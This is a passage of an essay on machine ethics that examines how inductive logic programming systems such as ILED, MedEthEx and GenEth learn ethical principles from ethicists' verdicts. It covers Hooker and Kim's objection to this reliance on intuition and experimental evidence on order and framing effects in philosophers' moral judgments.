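| 5 | Neither exploits emotions nor spreads a false belief | Not unethical | No change |

In the notation of the article, the rule after the second example is `unethical(X1) ← answer(X1), not_SupportEvidence(X1)`.

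ILED first turns an unethical example into the most specific rule possible, with every relevant fact as a condition. It stores this rule and works with a shorter, more general one. After the first example, the working rule is so general that it classifies every answer as unethical. The second example contradicts it, so ILED adds a condition from the specific rule. GenEth also narrows a principle that is too general at first, but it starts over with each new case, whereas ILED revises its existing rules. ILED's approach is useful for a chatbot that is meant to keep learning from conversations.

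The demonstration also shows how much the learned rules depend on the trainer's judgments. Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach the chatbot that it may appeal to customers' emotions but must not stir up fear, rage or sadness to manipulate them. The rules learned after the fifth example don't include this restriction. The trainer described the fourth answer as exploiting emotions but still called it acceptable, so the examples gave ILED no basis for using emotions as a condition. A chatbot with these rules could frighten a customer into buying insurance as long as every statement was true and supported by evidence. To express the intended rule, the designers would need a condition that distinguishes manipulation from a harmless appeal to feelings.

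Missing facts cause a further difficulty. In the third, fourth and fifth examples, the trainer did not say whether any evidence supported the answer. If the program took this to mean that there was no evidence, it would reject the fourth and fifth answers under the first rule, though the trainer had approved them. The rules fit the trainer's verdicts only if the program counts missing information in the answer's favour. The chatbot would then allow a health claim that nobody had checked, although unsupported health claims were the first thing the trainer taught it to avoid.

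The Andersons' systems have a similar weak point, since people supply the duty values. In the customer-service monitor, the recorded facts already contain much of the judgment. Once somebody has recorded that an answer spreads a false belief, calling it unethical takes little further thought. A language model could probably extract such facts from a conversation today, which would save the trainer a lot of typing. But the model would then determine what counts as a false belief or as exploitation, and the readable rules would explain only the easy part of the verdict. A sensible test would compare the extracted facts with those that people record, separately from the final verdicts.

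Dyoub and colleagues describe their test as a preliminary experiment. They stored a small set of examples in a database and ran ILED on it, but they report no score on answers the program had not seen. They planned to test the chatbot in a real chat later. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) describe the same design in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* and report no evaluation of it.

In the 2020 article, Dyoub and colleagues mainly argue for logic programming over machine-learning methods whose workings people cannot inspect. Ethical examples are scarce, but ILP can learn from a handful, as the table above illustrates, and it produces rules that people can read. As evidence that such rules are useful in practice, they cite an experiment in which people could not work out a relation from the data themselves but applied it correctly once given the ILP program's definition. This supports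 the claim that people can understand learned rules, but the experiment did not concern ethics, and a rule that people understand can still be a bad one.

It is less clear who should decide the rules. Dyoub and colleagues say that explicit ethical rules should come from competent judges or ethicists, or that a program may generate them if a consensus of ethicists approves. In their design, however, a trainer gives the verdicts, and the general principles come from the company's own code. They also recommend ethical chatbots to companies to increase customer loyalty and profits. An honest answer is often profitable too, but it may not be when a customer asks whether a cheaper rival product would do just as well. If the trainer marks an evasive reply as acceptable, ILED will learn a rule that permits it.

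## The objection that the learned principles depend on human intuition

An ILP program fits its rules to whatever verdicts it receives, whether they come from a company's trainer or a professor of medical ethics, so wrong verdicts will produce wrong rules. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim of Carnegie Mellon University make this dependence their main objection to the Andersons' work. They write that nobody has done more than the Andersons to develop machine ethics, and they agree that a machine needs principles, some of which must protect individuals even when other people would gain from sacrificing them. But they consider Ross's prima facie duties the wrong basis for such principles, because the resulting system relies on moral intuition and treats autonomy badly.

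### Where human judgment enters

Hooker and Kim mainly discuss the ethicists' verdicts, but people also make moral judgments at other points in building and testing the programs.

| What someone has to decide | In MedEthEx | In GenEth |
|---|---|---|
| Which duties matter | The designers took three from Beauchamp and Childress | An ethicist names the features and approves each duty |
| How many degrees each duty has | The designers set the scale | The ethicist adds degrees to resolve contradictions |
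| How far an action satisfies each duty | Ethicists define the values, and a health worker supplies the facts | The ethicist gives the values |
| Which action is better | Buchanan and Brock's book and the project's ethicist | The ethicist, on behalf of a consensus |
| Which cases to train on | The researchers choose cases on which they believe ethicists agree | The ethicist does the same |
| Whether the result is right | The same ethicists judge the other 14 cases | Five ethicists, one of them from the project |

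The table contains medical forecasts as well as moral intuitions. The claim that an untreated infection will probably kill a patient is a medical forecast, and only the decision to count his death as a severe violation of nonmaleficence is a moral one. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons openly say that they used ethicists' intuitions to determine both the degree to which an action satisfies a duty and which action is preferable.

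These two kinds of judgment can each be used to justify the other. In GenEth's dialogue about medication, the ethicist decided that the system should not notify the overseer when the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, because this respects the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a justification and found only the authors' expert opinion. If notifying scored 0 for autonomy, benefit would be the only duty at stake, and the ethicist would have chosen the action that does worse on it. So the ethicist needs the autonomy score to make sense of the verdict, but the main evidence for the score is the verdict.

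### What one reversed verdict changes

The effect of a single verdict can be worked out by hand using only the numbers in the published articles, though the articles don't include this calculation. In one of MedEthEx's training cases, a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The ethicists judged that the doctor should try again to change his mind. Someone else might think it kinder to leave a dying man in peace. Suppose the project's ethicist had thought so, and had judged the other three training cases as before.

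The chemotherapy case then changes from (2, 2, −2) to (−2, −2, 2), with the differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order. The program has to cover these positive cases:

- antibiotic: (−4, −4, 3)
- virus: (0, −2, 2)
- chemotherapy: (−2, −2, 2)
- surgery: (0, 4, −2)

It must also exclude the same four with all signs reversed. The antibiotic case again needs an autonomy bound of 3, because nothing else can exclude the reversed surgery case, (0, −4, 2). The virus case needs an autonomy bound of −1 and a beneficence bound of −3, as before. But it no longer needs a bound on nonmaleficence. That bound was there only to exclude (−2, −2, 2), which has now become a positive case, and the virus clause covers it. The surgery case keeps its own clause. The new principle therefore has three clauses:

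$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{full autonomy:}\quad & \Delta A \ge 3\\
\text{low stakes:}\quad & \Delta B \ge -3,\ \ \Delta A \ge -1\\
\text{benefit:}\quad & \Delta B \ge 3,\ \ \Delta A \ge -2
\end{aligned}
$$

Harm to the patient has disappeared from the principle altogether. The worker should now challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and there is a severe violation of beneficence. Nothing changes in the nine cases of full autonomy, but four of the other nine verdicts do:

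| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Significant benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | **Accept** (was: try again) | **Accept** (was: try again) | Try again |
| Severe harm | **Accept** (was: try again) | **Accept** (was: try again) | Try again |

Two of the changes involve severe harm that the worker could have prevented. For example, a patient refuses a blood thinner because of a false rumour. Without the drug he will probably have a fatal stroke, although taking it won't make him feel any better. Under the new principle, the worker should accept his refusal.

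The ethicist in this example judged one case with *some* harm. The program extended his verdict to severe harm, a conclusion he never stated, because no training case contradicted it. The new principle is complete and consistent for all 18 cases, so the program would give no warning. Anderson and colleagues took the original principle as support for Ross's view that nonmaleficence outweighs beneficence, but the new one would seem to support the opposite.

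Reversing the antibiotic verdict would change the principle even more. If the ethicist had judged that the worker should press a patient whose religion forbids medication, the full-autonomy clause would disappear. The harm and benefit clauses would also lose their autonomy bound of −2, which served only to exclude that case, so they would apply however autonomous the refusal was. Seven of the nine verdicts on fully autonomous refusals would change to "try again". Many doctors would also have said to try again before medicine turned away from paternalism, and the same program, trained on a consensus of that time, would have produced a paternalistic principle.

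Anderson and colleagues could naturally reply that the program corrects its clauses when new cases require it. In this example, it corrects only some of the errors. Suppose the researchers go back to the mistaken chemotherapy verdict and add the blood-thinner case, (4, 0, −2), with the verdict "try again". The program learns a new clause, requiring at least 3 for nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy, and gives the low-stakes clause a nonmaleficence bound of −3. Both verdicts about severe harm are now right again, but the two about some harm are still wrong, and the principle has become "challenge a doubtful refusal if severe harm or a significant benefit is at stake". This rule looks sensible, and a reader who didn't know the original would have little reason to doubt it.

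Adding the patient who refuses tablets for high blood pressure works better. His case is (2, 0, −2). If the ethicist judges that the worker should try again, the program has to cover this case while excluding the reversed chemotherapy case, (2, 2, −2). It can't do both, because the chemotherapy case is at least as high in every differential, and any clause that covers the blood-pressure patient therefore covers the chemotherapy case too. The program can't find a complete and consistent principle, so the researchers learn that either one of the verdicts is wrong or the description of the cases leaves something out.

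Revision guards against a mistaken verdict that conflicts with others, but not against a mistake that the ethicist makes consistently. For example, someone who thinks that moderate harm never justifies pressing a patient to reconsider will also accept the blood-pressure patient's refusal, and the program will find a set of clauses that fits this view.

### Intuitions as evidence

Hooker and Kim accept that intuition may be an important part of moral reasoning, as it is in reflective equilibrium. But they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that an intuition is not itself an argument. For example, telling a doctor that an ethicist thought she should press the chemotherapy patient does not give her a reason to do so.

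Hooker and Kim quote Ross's reply that the convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics. A physicist can use a thermometer reading as evidence for a theory, even though the reading isn't an argument. On this view, the Andersons need each verdict only to be reliable, and the learned principle gains support by fitting many such verdicts.

The ethicists also gave some reasons, saying for instance that the worker should accept the antibiotic patient's refusal because a patient should control what happens to his own body. But that reason also applies to the chemotherapy patient and the patient with the virus. The ethicists judged without further argument that doubtful autonomy and a few months of life justify another attempt, whereas doubtful autonomy and some relief of symptoms don't, and the program learns this weighing.

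I think the reply succeeds against the literal charge, since evidence doesn't have to be an argument. But ethics still differs from physics in a way that matters for the method. A physicist can check a thermometer against the freezing point of water, while the Andersons check ethicists only against other ethicists, so they have no independent way to find out whether the ethicists' judgments share an error. How serious this is depends on whether anything better is available. Hooker and Kim believe one can start from the consistency of an agent's reasons instead.

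### Irrelevant influences on a verdict

Another worry is that moral intuitions are less consistent than people think. Hooker and Kim cite experimental philosophers who report that morally irrelevant features of a situation can change people's intuitions. In slides for a talk, the psychologist Joshua Greene makes a similar point about programming ethics, saying that those who trust people's moral intuitions will "get all of the bugs along with the features".

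The Andersons' representation gives some protection from irrelevant influences. An action in GenEth is only a list of duty values, so the principle cannot depend on anything without a duty value, such as the patient's accent or the order in which two cases arrive. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson said that machine ethics can offer "consistent, impartial treatment of like cases."

But an irrelevant influence affects the ethicist's verdict before GenEth learns from it. GenEth detects a problem only if two cases with the same values get opposite verdicts. The published training sets contain four and six cases, and no case appears in two wordings. If a sad detail about the chemotherapy patient's family had swayed the ethicist, four answers would have changed without producing a contradiction. The researchers could easily address this by giving the ethicist each case several times, in different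 words and a different order, and training the program only on verdicts that stay the same.

Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, also start from the variation in people's intuitions but draw a different conclusion. They ask machine ethicists to make their theories consistent with empirical data on human moral cognition. They argue that philosophers have no accepted account of free will, persons or moral agency, and that a machine that makes moral judgments needs all three concepts. They therefore want to study the everyday concepts behind our intuitions and build computational models of them. In a case study of intuitions about the self and causal responsibility, they suggest that much of the variation comes from how people's ability to work out what others think interacts with the way they organise their knowledge.

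This is a request for more attention to intuition, so it hardly supports Hooker and Kim's proposal. But it does point to a gap in GenEth, which accepts an ethicist's verdict as input without any model of how the ethicist reached it. With such a model, researchers could discard a verdict traced to an irrelevant detail instead of waiting for a contradiction.

### Whether ethicists do better

The Andersons rely on ethicists rather than people in general, and have long defended this choice. In their 2007 article, Machine Ethics, they wrote that people don't become experts in ethics just by making ethical decisions every day. In the 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, they said that the expertise "comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Michael Anderson went further in the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, describing most people's intuitive approach as riddled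 with partiality and inconsistency.

Hooker and Kim reply that, according to the evidence, professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from those of ordinary people, and they cite a review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. In a footnote, they concede that the review covers studies of whether ethicists behave as their own moral beliefs require, not studies of their intuitions. To connect the two, Hooker and Kim assume that if people often use intuitions to guide their behaviour, then ethicists who behave no better than others probably have no better intuitions.

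This inference is weak. A doctor who smokes may still give good advice about smoking, and an ethicist who fails to visit her mother may know that she ought to. The Andersons only need ethicists to judge other people's cases well. Experiments that put dilemmas to philosophers are much better evidence on this question than studies of their conduct.

The Andersons' side of the argument isn't strong either. Long study of medical ethics surely teaches people useful distinctions, such as between a patient who understands his illness and one who is in denial, but it's less clear that it makes them better at weighing duties against each other. An ethicist who wrongly advises a doctor to accept a patient's refusal of treatment may never find out, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next morning whether a forecast was right. It's also hard to say what would show that the ethicist's advice was wrong.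 The burden of proof seems to be on the Andersons, since they agree that untrained intuition is unreliable and claim that training makes it reliable.

Anderson and Anderson can reply by appealing to consensus. They reject the view that all value judgments are relative, and maintain that ethicists agree in many particular cases both on what matters and on what to do. They want to train machines only on such cases. Requiring agreement filters out errors effectively if the ethicists judge independently. Suppose that each of five ethicists gets one in five verdicts wrong. All five then give the right answer in about 33% of cases and the wrong one in about 0.03%, so only about one in a thousand unanimous verdicts is wrong.

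However, ethicists read the same books and often learn from the same teachers, and their agreement does not remove an error they share. MedEthEx's consensus also rested on one book and one ethicist whose views the researchers believed to be typical. With GenEth, the four outside ethicists split evenly on six of the 28 test questions. Using only consensus cases is a good rule, but the Andersons did not apply it very strictly. They could quite easily do so by asking a dozen ethicists to judge the training cases separately before training the program on them.

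### Machines as a remedy for human error

Hooker and Kim next argue that relying on intuition defeats the purpose of machine ethics. A main reason for building self-driving cars is that human error causes many accidents, so a car that involves people less should be safer. They conclude that if human moral intuition is also unreliable, a machine's ethics should avoid it.

The comparison conflates lapses with errors in the standards themselves. Most of the mistakes that self-driving cars are expected to prevent are lapses by drivers who know what they ought to do but are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. People still set the standards for good driving, such as that hitting a pedestrian is worse than scratching a bumper. Machine ethics could prevent moral lapses in the same way. A nurse at the end of a double shift may accept a patient's refusal because she wants to go home, while a program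 would apply a judgment that an ethicist had time to think through.

Anderson and Anderson objected to Ross that people who consult their intuitions in the middle of a conflict may favour themselves, like the man who would rather not climb a ladder. An ethicist who judges the same conflict as a training case has no such motive. The Andersons' method still relies on intuition, but self-serving judgment is less likely because an ethicist supplies the intuition beforehand.

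Other researchers hope to improve human judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explore how AI could help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in bioethics, using the allocation of kidneys for transplant as their test case. Hooker and Kim cite Sinnott-Armstrong, among other philosophers, on the unreliability of intuitions, so someone can take that problem seriously and still start from human judgments.

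I therefore don't think this argument works as Hooker and Kim state it, but a narrower version does. A doctor with a bad intuition affects only her own patients, and a colleague may do better, whereas a program with a bad principle makes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. The Andersons also hope to do more than prevent lapses. Susan Anderson said in 2021 that we are not ideal beings and can do better than to model machines on human behaviour. Machines trained by her method could behave better than ethicists do, but their success is measured by agreement with ethicists' judgements, so a machine that judged better than ethicists would be marked down for it.

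In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) doubts that machine ethics will ensure good social outcomes from intelligent systems, and identifies several limitations that he considers inherent in the approach. His criticism is of machine ethics in general, so it applies to Hooker and Kim's own proposal as much as to the Andersons' programs.

### Cases on which ethicists disagree

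A method that learns from consensus can't learn from cases where there is none. Anderson and Anderson respond that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They add that such cases may be rarer than expected, because people agree more easily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to choose in such a case, and that not choosing is also a choice. They also find it odd that a field hoping to make progress on dilemmas human ethicists can't resolve would give up on those dilemmas.

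The Andersons' rule makes good sense for MedEthEx, which can return the question to a doctor, but much less sense for a car. In GenEth's driving dilemma, the system either takes control or leaves the driver in control, so declining to decide is the same as choosing the second option. Designers could still follow the rule by keeping machines out of areas where disputed choices are likely to arise. For a long time, the Andersons wanted to keep machines out of life-and-death decisions for this reason.

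Susan Anderson explained in the 2021 interview why she had changed her mind about driverless cars. Human drivers are often distracted, tired or impaired, so replacing them would save lives, and forbidding the cars because ethicists disagree about rare accidents would lead to more deaths than any answer to the dispute. She suggested asking the public what the cars should do and adopting the majority's view, mainly so that people would accept the cars. She thought this consistent with the old rule against letting machines decide disputed cases, since the people who gave the cars their rules would have made the decisions. This defence seems too easy, because people also supply the verdicts from which GenEth learns. In this sense no machine ever decides anything, and the rule would forbid nothing.

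Another reply is more successful. Anderson and Anderson claim that GenEth shows whether ethicists disagree because they see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. Suppose, for example, that one ethicist wants the chemotherapy patient's doctor to try again and another wants her to accept his refusal.

- The second ethicist might regard the patient's denial as his own settled way of facing death, and so score his decision as fully autonomous. The differentials for accepting are then (−2, −2, 3), and the original principle already recommends accepting. The two agree on the principle and disagree about the patient, and a conversation with him might settle the matter.
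- She might think that the treatment would destroy his peace of mind, which the three duties don't mention. GenEth would add a feature, and the first ethicist could say whether he accepts it.
- She might agree with all six values and still prefer to leave him alone. The program could then learn one principle from each ethicist and list the four verdicts on which they differ, including the patient who refuses a blood thinner. She might well reconsider when she sees that one.

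That helps people who disagree, though it doesn't tell a machine what to do in the meantime. The Andersons also missed an opportunity to use it in the Ethical Turing Test, where the ethicists chose between actions without entering features or degrees. The published results therefore show where the 17 dissenting answers occurred but not the reasons for them.

Anderson and Anderson briefly suggest handling partial agreement by attaching a degree of certainty to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority for the cases behind it. A care robot might then act at once on a clause that every ethicist supports, but call a nurse before acting on one that only three out of five support. This would suit disputes about eldercare quite well. A car about to hit something has no time to consult anyone, and Michael Anderson's advice to pick either action when time runs out may be the best this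 method can offer.

A learned principle gives answers outside the cases on which ethicists agree, including dilemmas they cannot resolve. But those answers depend partly on how far the program extends its clauses. When it extends them to severe harm that no ethicist has considered, or ranks each of two actions above the other, there is no reason to consider the result a moral discovery.

### The manager and the shareholders

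Hooker and Kim's second objection is that the Andersons have no adequate notion of autonomy. Hooker and Kim say the Andersons' scores work in the medical dilemma because there is only one patient, who is also the only person to benefit. They imagine a company that sends a manager to prison by testifying falsely that she committed fraud, to satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders gain one unit each, the system has to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to avoid recommending the false testimony. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people own shares.

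This wrongly assumes that the system adds up duty values. In their medical example, notifying has the values (0, 1, −2) and not notifying has (0, −1, 2). These add up to −1 and 1, so addition happens to produce the ethicists' answer, and the example doesn't reveal the mistake. The Andersons' learned principles compare each differential with a lower bound, and Anderson and colleagues rejected weighted sums as early as 2006.

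MedEthEx's principle protects the manager without requiring an enormous number. If false testimony scores −2 for autonomy and refusing to testify scores +2, the autonomy differential for refusing is 4. This satisfies the full-autonomy clause, which places no limit on the benefit that the company forgoes. The differential for testifying falsely is −4, and all four clauses fail, so refusing is preferable regardless of the number of shareholders.

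So the objection fails as stated, but the protection comes from the antibiotic case, not the method. GenEth's principle for medication has no full-autonomy clause. Its benefit clause requires only a benefit differential of at least 3, so the false testimony satisfies it once enough shareholders gain. Refusing to give it satisfies the harm clause, because prison harms the manager. Under this principle, each action is then preferable to the other. A principle made of thresholds can protect a person against any number of small benefits, but only if the training cases produced a suitable clause.

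MedEthEx's protection of autonomy is also too strong. If a man with a dangerous infection refuses to stay in isolation, leaving him free scores 4 points better on autonomy than confining him, so the full-autonomy clause favours that choice however many people he infects. Ross thought any duty could give way to a stronger one, and Susan Anderson said in 2021 that no duty should count as absolute. Yet the clause makes respect for autonomy absolute, because in the training cases nobody but the patient stood to suffer.

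Adding the infected man as a training case would not by itself fix this. If leaving him free does severe harm and neither option benefits anyone, the case's differentials are (−4, 0, 4). These are at least as high as the antibiotic case's (−4, −4, 3) in every duty, so any clause that allows the antibiotic patient to refuse his drug also allows the infected man to leave. Under GenEth's method, the ethicist would then have to say what distinguishes the cases, and the obvious answer is that the antibiotic patient endangers himself while the infected man endangers strangers. That would be a good outcome, and the kind of clarification the Andersons hope for.

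Part of Hooker and Kim's objection still applies. Anderson and colleagues combine the number of people affected with the intensity and duration of an effect into a single duty value, but they give no formula for doing so. If they add the values for several people at this stage, the sum that Hooker and Kim object to is already part of the duty value when the principle is applied.

Suppose that a patient refuses a cough medicine that would make her a little more comfortable. Notifying the overseer scores 1 for benefit and not notifying scores −1. The differential of 2 is below the bound of 3, so under GenEth's principle the system should leave her alone. Now suppose that her cough also keeps the woman in the next bed awake, so the medicine would make both of them a little more comfortable. If the two benefits add up, the scores become 2 and −2 and the differential is 4, the same as if the medicine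 relieved one patient of debilitating symptoms. The system should now notify the overseer.

The designers could avoid this by not adding scores across people, so that a benefit never scores above 2 however many people share it. Saving ten people would then count the same as saving ten thousand, which would be a serious fault in search and rescue, one of the areas for which the Andersons used GenEth. The designers could instead count the number of people affected for some duties and not for others, but someone would have to decide which duties, and the obvious way to decide is to ask ethicists about more cases.

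Hooker and Kim are also right that the scores for autonomy are not based on a definition. The Andersons explain when a patient's decision is autonomous, but not what generally counts as violating his autonomy, or how to judge the severity of a violation. Trying again to persuade him scores −1 in MedEthEx, and notifying an overseer scores −1 in GenEth's dialogue but −2 in the later value-driven agent. Hooker and Kim think that notifying does not violate autonomy unless it interferes with something the patient plans to do. A designer who wants to know whether a robot may tell a patient's daughter about a missed tablet cannot get the answer from the Andersons' theory and has to ask an ethicist for a score.

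## Evidence on the reliability of ethicists' moral judgments

Hooker and Kim cite a review of how ethicists behave, but other researchers have asked professional philosophers to judge moral cases. They can't check the answers against a list of correct ones, so they test for consistency. They write two versions of a case that differ only in morally irrelevant ways, give each version to a different group, and compare the answers. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the irrelevant difference has influenced some of the philosophers.

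The experiments bear on the expertise defence. As Rini describes it in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, untrained people's unreliable moral intuitions are no reason to doubt philosophers, just as untrained people's mistakes in mathematics or physics are no reason to doubt experts in those subjects. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less susceptible to irrelevant factors.

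### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave two versions of the trolley problem to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which version came first. In both versions, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. The table shows how many people rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

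| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| The 91 philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Most people disapprove of pushing the man whether they read about that case before or after the switch case, but they are more likely to condemn flipping the switch if they have just condemned the push. Philosophers showed this order effect about as much as non-philosophers did. The two groups also showed order effects of similar size in cases about moral luck and about the difference between acting and failing to act.

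The order in which philosophers saw the cases also seemed to affect which general principles they accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favored the same response, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers may use their skill to find principles that justify verdicts they have already reached.

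In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a larger experiment that tested whether expertise and reflection reduce bias in philosophers' judgments. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to reflect on each case and consider how they would respond if it were described differently, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others.

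On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Philosophers showed about the same effect as other academics. Reflection didn't reduce it, and neither did familiarity with the problem, claimed expertise, or a claim to have held a stable opinion beforehand. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equivalent when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the two groups' shifts could be due to chance.

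The effect on general principles did not reappear. 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing the other case first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had changed several parts of the earlier experiment, including the other cases in the questionnaire, so the first result may depend on conditions they have not identified. The effect on verdicts about cases is much better established than the effect on principles.

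### The wording and the point of view

The larger experiment also tested the effect of wording, using a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A will save 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read how many people would die under the same two programs. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when they were described as lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

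The wording therefore shifted the philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points, but this was not obviously a mistake. Both programs save 200 people on average, so someone might consider either acceptable and choose between them based on the wording. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested another explanation, that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on the problem should know that the numbers are exact, yet the effect was no smaller among those experts.

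Tobia and colleagues tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. They used the philosopher Bernard Williams's story in which a captain will shoot 20 prisoners unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. Among 62 philosophers at a conference, 36% thought they would be obliged to shoot if they were the visitor, but only 9% thought Jim was. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% thought they would be obliged to shoot, but 53% thought Jim was. In a second experiment, 49 philosophers read the Switch case, and 89% thought they were permitted to throw the switch, while 64% thought someone called John was.

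These samples are small. The percentages in the second experiment correspond to 24 of 27 philosophers and 14 of 22, and a single different answer could have made the result non-significant by the usual threshold. A later and larger experiment found no such effect in philosophers or anyone else, so relying on this one would be unwise.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment on five biases. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise to divert a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version that ended with the fisherman being killed instead.

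Across all five cases, the wording influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In individual cases, philosophers showed a clear effect only in a version of the disease problem, while laypeople also showed one in the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for philosophers in some cases, though one that nobody could have predicted without an experiment.

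Even this advantage is uncertain, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another when the two groups hardly differ. Wiegmann also acknowledged, in reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, that the laypeople's result in the shark case would not be significant after correcting for the testing of several effects. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that philosophers are worse than other people, and their slight advantage may be real.

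*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how moral judgments in general change when the same outcome is described positively or negatively, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was *d* = 0.50 when different people saw the two descriptions, and *d* = 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish experiments that find an effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.22 means that about 59% of one group rate the action above the other group's average, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. The effect of wording on the philosophers' responses to the disease problem is therefore unusually strong.

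### Do such effects make intuitions unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of that meta-analysis, thinks that framing effects undermine a view called moral intuitionism, on which some moral judgments are justified without support from any others. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in steps:

1. An intuition formed under conditions that make it unreliable is unjustified without support from some further inference, provided that we ought to know about the problem.
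2. Wherever framing influences our intuitions, it makes them unreliable.
3. Framing influences people's moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. We should be aware of this influence.
5. In all those situations, then, our moral intuitions remain unjustified until a further inference supports them.

Sinnott-Armstrong says only that intuitions need support, not that we should discard them. Finding a principle that connects many separate verdicts does little to confirm them, though the Andersons might hope it would provide this support. The ILP program would also have found a principle if the ethicist had given the opposite verdict on the chemotherapy patient.

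Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step and objects to the second. We rely on eyesight even though it sometimes misleads us, so Sinnott-Armstrong has to show that framing is likely enough to determine what a person believes. She estimates this likelihood from published experiments. In one, people judged whether a man who lies about a used car behaves worse if the buyer is his friend than if she is a stranger. In one order of presentation 88% thought so, and in the other 66%. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference, 22%, as the chance that the order determined a person's judgment, which leaves 78% whose judgment would have stayed the same. McDonald, Graves and colleagues report that her overall figure for stable judgments is about 80%.

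They criticise the calculation, and the used car case shows why. The 22 points are a net difference, so if the order moved some people one way and others the opposite way, the movements partly cancel out, and the share who would have changed their minds could be anything from 22% to 46%. Taken at face value, the results for Jim and the prisoners illustrate the problem. In an audience of equal numbers of philosophers and undergraduates, about 28% would say that they themselves were obliged to shoot and 31% that Jim was. The wording would seem to make almost no difference, although each group moved by at least 27 points.

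To measure how many people change their minds, researchers have to show the same person both versions of a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue for this design in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and use it to test four kinds of framing effect. However, people who notice that the two versions match may repeat their first answer just to be consistent.

Demaree-Cotton's calculation also understates her case, because when someone's answer depends on the wording, only one of the two answers is wrong. If both wordings are equally common, a 22% chance of switching produces errors in only 11% of judgments. Even the 47-point difference in the disease problem would produce errors in about 24%, assuming that every change goes in the same direction and that one of the programs really is better. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief is unjustified when a person should put its chance of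 error as high as 45%. Framing alone doesn't bring the error rate of most moral judgments close to that, though there may be other sources of error.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues note that the tolerable error rate also depends on what is at stake. An error rate of 11% might be tolerable in a robot that decides when to repeat a reminder, but not in a program that tells doctors when to let a patient refuse a life-saving drug. McDonald, Yin and colleagues made a similar point in an earlier article, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), replying to the philosopher Joshua May, who had argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. They dispute his estimates and add that even effects as small as he supposes would be a problem.

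Framing effects may also have an explanation other than unreliability. A writer on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people often hold several contradictory intuitions, each of which may be quite stable. This would fit Ross's theory well. The word "killed" could draw attention to a real duty not to injure the fisherman, and "saved" to an equally real duty to help the swimmers. An ethicist who sees only one description might then give too much weight to the duty it emphasises.

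### Singer's objection, and where moral theories begin

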